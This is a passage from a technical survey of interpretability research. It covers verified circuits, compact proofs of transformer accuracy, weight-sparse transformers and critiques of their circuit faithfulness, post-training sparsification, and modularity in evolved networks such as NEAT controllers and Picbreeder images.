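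All the proved circuits hold over the range, because the search accepts only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, which suggests that many ordinary circuits lack just a few components. But the comparison puts the ordinary search at a disadvantage, because it used no perturbed images. A search that also tested perturbed images would probably find circuits that hold more often, even without proofs. The result also depends on what counts as a match. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the winning digit keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the image-checked digit circuits held.

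The ranges are very small. In the digit test, each pixel could change by at most 0.01. When the researchers allowed 0.05, the average proved circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The proofs therefore describe a part only for inputs close to a few images, and widening the range can make the part nearly as large as the network.

Varying the values of the other components gave similar results. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by replacing those values with zeros or averages passed the stricter check. The proved digit circuits were smaller than the ordinary ones, with 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages, possibly because values from a nearly identical image disturb the network less than zeros do. Using such similar images also makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't cover cases where the other components are processing something quite different.

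### What counts as the smallest circuit

A proof that a circuit is sufficient doesn't show that every part of it is necessary. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network with two binary inputs and six components to distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit. The components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0, and the network combines them with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x2.

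| Kind of minimal circuit | Removing this breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component | all six |
| Locally minimal | any single component | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | any set of components | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | (no smaller circuit works) | 1 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, like the pair that added 5 and −5 in the previous section, so deleting either one breaks the circuit but deleting both leaves it working. The circuit made of components 2 and 4 has nothing that can be deleted without breaking it, yet it has no components in common with the smallest circuit. So even a strict search can return one of several quite different explanations.

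The simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The same property lets researchers merge explanations of different inputs. Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds when a circuit must pass both of their guarantees, the range for the rest includes the range for the input, and any mixture of activity from different inputs could also come from a single input. The last condition is demanding, and even the four-neuron network fails it, because a and b are never both 1. Hadad and colleagues don't report checking this condition on the classifiers they tested.

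Finding the smallest possible circuit is harder still. The method for this searches for small sets of components whose removal breaks the network, then for the fewest components that include at least one from every such set. Even in the digit network, with sets of at most three neurons, it needed thousands of verifier calls per image.

### Proofs about a whole transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how small transformers work to prove facts about their accuracy across all possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs would prove its accuracy, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the input. The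 researchers wanted shorter proofs that use knowledge of how the model works.

The model can be divided into three paths. One determines how much attention the head gives each number, another determines what the head copies from it, and a third goes directly from the last number to the output. The head's attention to a number is about 3.4 times its attention to the next smaller one, and it copies what it attends to. The direct path has little effect.

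Each proof gives a lower limit on accuracy. These are averages over the 151 models:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| The division into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also how the paths work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of combining the paths | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Dividing the model reduces the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. Using more of the explanation reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but the proved accuracy drops sharply because the explanation isn't exact.

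The last two rows show how much the method of combining parts can matter. Suppose two parts share an input y that is 0 or 1, and one adds y to a score while the other subtracts it. The sum is always 0. But finding the worst case for each part separately gives 0 for the first (when y is 0) and −1 for the second (when y is 1), which wrongly suggests that the sum could be −1. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the portion of one part that depends mainly on the shared input into the other before looking for the worst cases. That doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

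The proof must use the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out. This works if the remainder is small and enters only once. The attention scores, for example, come almost entirely from one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the scores are the product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case combination of the small remainders was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

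When a proof assumes the worst case for each part of a network, the errors can add up even if they don't in practice. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and found them in a model with only one layer. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up in practice. If so, proving something about a deep network would require either a great deal of computation to account for the unexplained remainder or settling for a very weak guarantee. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of assuming the worst case, though this would give up the certainty of a proof.

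Later work has extended compact proofs to transformers that do modular addition and related operations from group theory. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), these proofs also gave useful limits, and more detailed explanations gave better ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should make the proof shorter and tighter. But researchers still write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* explores whether features extracted automatically by a sparse crosscoder could help, but leaves turning its analysis of attention into a formal proof to future work.

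### Guarantees for single layers of language models

For ordinary language models, the available proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers read in place of a model's own activity. They used verifiers to prove upper limits on how far these stand-ins can depart from the real layer when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, the limits were looser in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so the looser limits aren't only due to the verifier overestimating the error.

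Training a stand-in for one GPT-2 layer to account for the verifier's limits reduced the proved error by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of this instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

Each of these proofs covers only one part of the model and depends on an unproved assumption. Ladner and Althoff build the range of inputs for each layer from activity at that layer, but they don't prove that the outputs of earlier layers stay within that range. To combine the layer proofs into a guarantee for the whole model, they would have to track the full set of possible values through every attention group and MLP, which current verifiers can't do for a complete language model.

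## Transformers trained with very few connections

Most of the methods so far look for parts in an ordinary network. Researchers can also train a network to have few connections from the start. The locality penalties described earlier do this, but only in small networks that play simple games or compute short formulas. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a stricter version of the idea to language models. They trained transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, then traced a few of the models' behaviours connection by connection.

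### Keeping one weight in a thousand

A weight of exactly zero removes an edge from the computational graph, so nobody has to decide whether a very small weight matters. To get these zeros, Gao and colleagues keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix after every step of gradient descent, and set the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 and half are kept, then 0.1 and 0.05 become zero. The next step can still change all four, so a zeroed weight comes back if it grows large enough. All the weights are kept at first, and the share kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is left.

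The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels. At many points, the network sets all but the largest quarter of the values to zero.

Removing more weights from a model of fixed width makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. Spreading a million weights over 10,000 neurons instead of 1,000 reduces the average number of connections per neuron from 1,000 to 100. A wider model also has less need to store several concepts in one neuron.

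### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

The nodes are as small as possible. A node is a single neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or one channel of the residual stream at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel is therefore part of a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

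To find the circuit for a task, the researchers freeze the weights and train a mask with one switch per node, much as SAVED does. They fix the deleted nodes at their average values over the training text and look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task. At that loss, the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15). When they delete only the circuit from the model, it performs much worse on the task.

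At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The main measure of size is the number of edges. This favours sparse models, because the search removes nodes and then counts every edge between those that remain. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense circuit has 100 edges, while a sparse one might have 20. The difference still reflects a real advantage, because the sparse circuit is easier to read.

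A more serious concern is that the comparison holds constant how well the circuits do the task, rather than how closely they match the full models. A circuit can be smaller simply because it matches its model less closely, so in the work on vision transformers described earlier, Zhang compared circuits that matched their models equally well.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in four steps:

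1. The opening token, either `("` or `('`, writes to the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read it. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it gives the type.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is roughly constant, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quote.
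4. The head copies the type to the final position, where it makes the matching closing quote more likely.

To see how the third step ignores the text in between, suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 8 and each of the 20 other tokens gets 0. The quote's share of the attention is then e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20) ≈ 0.993. If the quote has a value of 1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, and the other tokens have values of 0, the head adds 0.993 or −0.993.

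Gao and colleagues checked whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all the training text. Loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore accounts for about 82% of what the query contributes, and the remaining 18% must come from text on which the query varies. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to things outside the task.

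### The other 32 connections

The circuit's four main components are the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value channel. They have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The task uses 9 of them, but a complete interface has to include all 41.

Some of the 32 connections may bring in values that the circuit holds at their averages. On other text, these values could affect when the quote detector switches on. Other connections may carry the detector's value to parts of the model that use it for something else, so a researcher studying those parts needs to know what the detector does. The four components may also not form a convex part, because the neurons are in the first MLP and the attention channels are in layer 10, and a path between them could run through other components.

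The count of 41 also omits interactions that don't pass through a weight. An attention head sums the scores from all its query-key pairs before converting them into shares of attention, so another pair in the same head could draw attention away from the quote. The rescaling steps depend on the whole residual stream. Because only the largest quarter of the values pass through, a few large values elsewhere can switch a node off.

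Even so, 41 is a remarkably small number. In a dense transformer with 2,048 channels, four components of this kind would have 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 edges. One person could look at all 41, and Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to understand this circuit without any data from the task. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied closely:

| Behaviour | Components | Edges to the rest of the network |
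|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |
| Counting brackets, simplified | 6 | 283 |
| Counting brackets, with the components left out of the simple version | 65 | 1,500 |

The second circuit handles code that starts with `current = set()` or `current = ""`. One attention head copies the name `current` onto the token that gives the type. Later, when the name appears again, a second head uses the copied name to find that token and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit only roughly. Each of the three circuits took about a day's work, and the team chose them because they looked simple, so a typical circuit is probably harder.

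### A bracket counter and its mistakes

The bracket task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat or `]]` if it is nested. After some simplification by hand, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Each open bracket switches on a value channel in a layer-2 attention head. The head attends almost equally to every token, so its output is the average of this channel over the text so far. A second head, in layer 4, favours `]]` if this average exceeds a threshold.

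A program would add one for each open bracket and subtract one for each closed bracket. The model measures how common open brackets are instead, which is a cruder method and suggests ways to fool it. Here are some made-up examples with a threshold of 0.2:

| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | `]` | `]` |
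| Nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray open brackets | 3 | 12 | 0.25 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the real model. A code comment with unmatched open brackets made it close a flat list as if it were nested, and very long nested lists made it leave out a bracket. The second mistake correlated with the value of the channel that stores the average. It also appeared in dense models of similar ability, so it isn't specific to sparse training.

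This is better evidence than the circuit's low loss, because the researchers predicted how the complete model would behave on new kinds of input. But the prediction concerns only the main mechanism. To get down to four edges, they removed a layer-3 attention group that amplifies the average and rescaled the layer-2 output to compensate. In the full model, replacing the layer-3 contribution with a multiple of the layer-2 one raised loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer-3 contribution to zero. So the layer-3 group mostly, but not entirely, repeats the layer-2 signal.

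### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, repeated the main experiment with smaller, two-layer models trained on short stories. The sparse ones had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. All three sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but only two of them did on a third. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage doesn't come only from counting edges. The circuits were also fairly easy to read, but several did not match what the full model does.

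In one task, the model reads a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods," and continues with "she". Drori replaced this with a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, while the real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needs a larger circuit, but the model had no reason to learn this rule, so the search must have built the circuit from nodes that normally do other things. Earlier work that Drori cites found masks that perform well on image tasks in networks with random weights.

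Circuits for the real tasks had similar problems. In the full model, one attention head attends to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly only to names. One node is positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another node distinguishes questions from statements in the circuit, but its value at the end of a sentence doesn't do so in the full model.

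The clearest failure involves sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so two rules fit the data equally well:

| First name | Second name | Right pronoun | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: opposite of the second name |
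|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The full model was right 81% of the time when the genders matched, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15 on the mixed-gender sentences. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched. The four-neuron network had the same problem when the test data included only cases with x2 at 0, but Drori's search also produced different circuits on different runs.

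The rescaling steps may cause part of the problem. Zhang also had to limit them because they amplify whatever nodes remain. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger, and they handled same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in another.

Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. Because Drori used zeros and the models are so small, the failures may not all apply to the OpenAI circuits. But the OpenAI search has the same basic weakness, because it also optimizes only for a low task loss and a small circuit.

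Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits aren't fully faithful. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each deleted node's value with one the node had on some other text. Early on, they found this test much harder to pass than replacing the value with an average. The string circuit therefore probably shows one real way that the model closes strings, but a low loss alone doesn't show that it does.

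Drori blames the pruning method and thinks the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. A sparse model has the same few edges whichever method someone uses to choose among them. A commenter on the post suggested letting an adversary decide which deleted nodes to restore, as in the any-combination test. Nobody yet knows whether sparse models would keep their 16-fold advantage if circuits had to pass that test.

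### Comparing and joining sparse circuits

Sheng and Fu (2026) later showed how much circuit comparisons depend on the method. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, they trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose the next step in short logic proofs. They compared circuits from the dense version with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. It was much higher when they compared the ten top-ranked attention heads, but fell sharply once they broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

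Sheng and Fu also tested how circuits combine. To prove "(p and q) or r" from p and q, the model has to use the rule for "and" inside the rule for "or". The circuits for such combined proofs contained components that weren't in the circuits for the single rules. Removing these extra components from a sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs but left it largely unchanged on the simple ones. The extra components resemble the joining part in the three-part XOR example. Someone who understood only the circuits for the single rules would miss the part of the model that connects them.

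### Describing single weights over all text

The circuits above belong to particular tasks, but a complete interface has to cover everything that passes through an edge. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a person could describe when a single weight matters on any text the model might read. They set each weight in their sample to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify those places from the nearby tokens.

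They scored each function by restoring the weight only where the function says it matters, and then only where it says it doesn't:

```
recovery = share of the damage undone by restoring the weight where the function is true
inverse  = share of the damage undone by restoring it where the function is false
score    = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)
```

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the function is true leaves an increase of 0.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.008, the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A weight passes if it scores 0.75 or more. The function may be true for at most half of all tokens, because a function that is always true would otherwise score well on recovery.

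The strictest test uses ten new samples of text and requires the average score to be reliably high:

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

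These percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLPs. The figures depend on the test. The paper's summary gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models, while another version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35%, against 5% to 9% for the dense ones. Changing the language model that writes the functions can shift the results by up to 30 percentage points. But the order of the four models stayed the same in every variation that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried, so sparse training very probably makes single weights easier to describe.

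One weight helps to close strings by stopping the model from predicting a closing quote too early. Functions given only the current token scored −0.98 at best, since a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Functions that could look back eight tokens reached 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that these short functions can't express. A neuron that responds to numbers had nine incoming weights, several of which mattered for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits.

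At a rate of 15%, we would expect good descriptions for only about five of the 32 unused edges around the string circuit. The number could be higher, because about a quarter of the weights with large effects pass the strictest test. But these descriptions cover only when a weight matters. To combine parts, researchers also need to know what value the weight carries and how the next node uses it.

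Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, studied OpenAI's sparse model more broadly by recording which MLP outputs are active for 106 Python constructs and built-in functions. For six simple statements, including `import` and `break`, 10 of the 16 strongest outputs in one middle layer responded to the statement but not to the same word in a comment or a string. For built-in functions such as `print`, none of the 36 did. Wilam didn't delete any part of the model to test its effect, so the model may not use these outputs to process the statements.

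### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is mainly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Training also has to calculate updates for the deleted weights, because any of them might be restored.

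In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the method comes "at a terrible cost" and treats training new models as a drawback that the team accepts to get clean circuits. The team doesn't expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones, and hasn't found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to read. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

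In larger models, the circuit for a complicated behaviour could be too big for anyone to read, even if every edge in it is simple, because its nodes are single neurons and channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention group and each MLP. Each bridge had an encoder, which translated the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which did the reverse. They trained for accurate translation. They also ran mixtures of the two models, in which one computed the early layers and the other computed the rest, and trained the sparse model to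 make the mixtures predict the same next tokens as the dense model.

To test the bridges, the researchers took a channel in the sparse model that stores the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a double-quoted string, calculated how the channel would change if the quotes were single, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that is strongly negative on lines that should end in a colon, such as `while True`. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

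These tests show that a readable node in the sparse model can point to a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model has the same parts. The mixtures in training switch between the sparse and dense models only once, so they don't test whether sparse layers could replace dense ones in every combination. The team suggests training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, because explaining everything a large model does would take too many resources.

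### Adding sparsity after training

Researchers have since looked for ways to get sparse connections from existing models with less computation. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, which adds a layer of new units between them. For example, if four outputs are each the sum of the same four inputs, a single matrix needs 16 weights. If one new unit computes the sum, the two matrices need only eight, four coming in and four going out.

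They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, then adjusted the remaining weights with a little more training. The result had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. It used 20.6 million tokens of text, while the model trained from the start used 2.9 billion. Without the extra training, small errors built up across the layers and the loss was 3.90. The extra training optimises for good predictions, not agreement with GPT-2, so the finished model may no longer compute everything the way GPT-2 does.

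Yan and colleagues also compared circuits in the two models. On two of four tasks, deleting the circuit from the model trained to be sparse hardly harmed its performance, or even improved it. Those circuits can't have been necessary, which adds to doubts about whether a small circuit shows what the full model does. But this model kept about 32% of its weights, far more than the sparsest OpenAI models, and had no limit on how many values could be active. The same circuits might be necessary in a sparser model.

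Another method keeps the weights dense and reduces the number of tokens that each attention head attends to. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that models with up to 7 billion parameters can keep their original loss with about 0.4% of these attention connections. Circuits for particular tasks then had up to 100 times fewer edges between heads and MLPs. This method works on much larger models than sparse training does, but its nodes are whole heads and MLPs, which each still need an explanation.

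*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits neuron activity instead of weights. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which only eight can be active at each token. In a test of how well short descriptions predict when a neuron is active, its neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave its prediction, and the median was 12 neurons. However, each circuit explains only one prediction, while the OpenAI circuits have to work for a whole task.

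Ordinary dense models may have small circuits without being trained to have few connections. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe circuits in dense models with as few units as sparse autoencoder features do. But a part with few active neurons can still have a wide interface, because every neuron in a dense model, and in the model of Korznikov and colleagues, can write to every channel of the residual stream. Training a model so that most of its weights are zero removes most of those connections, whatever the text.

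## Networks produced by evolution

Sparse training starts with every connection and removes most of them, whereas neuroevolution can start with a few connections and add more. Neuroevolution imitates natural selection. A computer scores a population of networks on a task, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Because it needs no gradient, it can change which neurons exist and how they connect, as well as the weights.

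Networks evolved for one fixed task are often hard to divide into separate parts, even when the task itself has obvious parts. Yet some evolved networks are much more orderly than gradient-trained networks with the same output. The difference seems to depend on what selection rewards and the path evolution takes.

### Growing a network by mutation

In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, introduced a popular method called NEAT. It begins with very small networks. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or split a connection by putting a new node in the middle:

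```
start:                x1 --> y           x2 --> y
split x1 --> y:       x1 --> n --> y     x2 --> y
add a connection:     x1 --> n --> y     x2 --> y     x2 --> n
```

After the split, one value enters n and one leaves it. The connection added in the last line gives n a second incoming value. If that connection neither helps nor harms the network's score, selection does not favour removing it, so unnecessary connections can build up.

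NEAT can also combine two parent networks, though simple ways of doing this can lose useful neurons. Suppose both parents have the same three useful neurons, but one lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. Taking the first neuron from the second parent and the rest from the first gives C, B, C, which has lost A. NEAT avoids many such mistakes by numbering each new node or connection when it first appears and matching the parents' nodes and connections by number. It also groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mainly within their own species. A new node usually makes a network worse at first, and the reduced competition gives later mutations time to make the node useful.

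### A task with a left and a right half

Much of the research on evolved modules uses a small artificial retina. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) describes a version with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each half can show 16 patterns, of which eight count as objects. The network should output "yes" only if both halves contain an object, which is true for 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 possible inputs.

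Networks evolved for this fixed goal usually don't divide the task in the obvious way, where one part checks the left half, another checks the right, and each sends one bit to a third part that combines them. If they did, three tables with 16 + 16 + 4 = 36 cases would describe the whole network.

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon repeatedly changed the goal during evolution. The network sometimes had to detect an object on both sides and sometimes on either side. Each goal depends on whether there is an object on the left (p) and whether there is one on the right (q). If p and q are 1 for yes and 0 for no, the joining neuron can test whether p + q exceeds 1.5 for "both" or 0.5 for "either". A network that already has the three parts can therefore switch goals by changing only this threshold, while a tangled network may need many changes.

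Kashtan and Alon found that alternating goals produced modular networks that adapted quickly, whereas a fixed goal produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009).

Changing goals don't always have this effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose targets alternated as hosts and parasites adapted to each other. Modularity did not increase under any of the settings tried, or in a variant where only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest. Switching repeatedly between the same two goals may also fail to favour modularity, because a non-modular network might happen to be one mutation away from solving either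 goal, and selection would then favour it as much as a modular one.

### Making connections costly

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with the nodes placed to minimise this sum. Selection took the penalty into account only a quarter of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

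They ran 50 trials with the cost and 50 without it, each for 25,000 generations. The last two rows of the table come from additional tests, which started with networks that already solved their first task perfectly. Q is the modularity score defined earlier, where the two triangles joined by one edge scored 0.357.

| Measurement | Selection for accuracy only | Selection for accuracy and low connection cost |
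|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| One node answers the left question perfectly and another the right | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues got the 56% by splitting each network into two groups, using the split with the highest Q, and checking whether the left and right inputs fell into different groups. This doesn't measure how many values passed between the groups. The 39% is closer to what someone dividing a network needs, because a node that answers the left question perfectly could be the left part's only output. But other values may also have crossed the boundary, and most of the networks didn't have a pair of nodes that answered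 the left and right questions perfectly.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout the range, which helps explain why selecting for accuracy alone didn't produce modules. But among the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest connection costs, those with lower costs tended to be more modular.

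Some of this increase in Q doesn't depend on the task. Even among networks that Clune and colleagues generated at random, those with lower connection penalties tended to be more modular. Penalising connections also raised Q on a task that can't be split into left and right, telling whether any four pixels were on, though by less than on the divisible task. A high Q alone therefore doesn't show that a network has divided its work. Filan and colleagues similarly found that classifiers that had memorised random labels were clustered.

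The match between groups and subtasks is better evidence. Penalising the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, as did scrambling the positions of the inputs (Q = 0.35). The left and right groups therefore don't appear just because neighbouring inputs can be joined by short connections. When networks had to solve several separate XOR problems, each problem had its own module in nearly every trial with the penalty, and almost never without it.

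Ellefsen and colleagues rewarded evolving networks for matching a division suggested by a person. This worked well on the retina task. It worked less well on a robot-walking task, where the best division is not obvious and a reward for trying many different divisions worked better. That reward could also improve performance on tasks with no separable parts, so its success doesn't mean that evolution had found the right division.

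### Modularity in NEAT controllers

Evolved networks can also become more modular without a penalty on connections or a changing goal. Munn and Gallagher (2022), in *Modularity in NEAT Reinforcement Learning Networks*, used NEAT to evolve controllers for three simulated tasks: walking on two legs, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a jointed pendulum. They ran each task 20 times and measured the modularity, Q, of the best network in every generation. Q rose in all three tasks, and in the walking and pendulum tasks it kept rising after performance had levelled off.

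Growth alone could explain this. The largest possible Q tends to rise as a sparse graph gets bigger, even if the graph has no modules in any useful sense. For example, the best Q is 0.17 for a chain of four nodes and 0.55 for a chain of 16. Munn and Gallagher suggest that NEAT may favour larger networks and that modularity balances the added complexity. They did not compare the controllers with random networks of the same size, a comparison Filan did make for classifiers.

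The researchers also rewarded networks directly for a higher modularity score, Q, on the walking task. The networks became more modular but did not walk significantly better. In a separate search that kept the best network for each level of modularity, reasonably good walkers appeared at every level, and the best had a Q between 0.25 and 0.5. Nobody checked whether the groups in these networks had distinct jobs, such as moving one leg.

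### Networks that draw pictures

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes striking claims about the structure of evolved networks that each draw a single picture. These networks, called compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), take in a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and output the pixel's colour. Running a CPPN on every pixel produces the whole image.

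The image therefore shows the network's output for every input, which is impossible for a language model. Researchers can also draw a picture for each hidden neuron by recording its value at every pixel. A neuron that responds only in the middle of the image appears as a spot, and one that responds the same way on the left and right appears as a symmetrical pattern.

CPPNs use several activation functions, including sine waves and a bell-shaped curve, which make regular patterns easy to produce. For example, the bell curve 2e^(−x²) − 1 has the value 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so anything a later neuron computes from the curve's value alone will be the same on both sides of the picture.

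The evolved CPPNs came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images using a version of NEAT. The site showed a user 15 images at a time, and the user chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Users could publish an image for others to develop further. They had no set target, so someone who noticed an egg starting to look like a teapot could decide to breed teapots. Users discovered thousands of recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

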